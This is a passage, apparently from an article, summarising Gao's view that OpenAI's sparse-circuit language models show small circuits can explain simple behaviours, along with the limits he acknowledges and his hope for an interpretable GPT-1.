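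Gao's best evidence comes from models that OpenAI built to be easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models trained with far fewer active connections than usual, in which researchers found small circuits that were enough to perform simple behaviours. According to Gao, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as the Anna and Ben example. He acknowledges that this doesn't explain an existing model, since the researchers trained new ones, and that every current method scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding. He considers an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, to be a target within reach.
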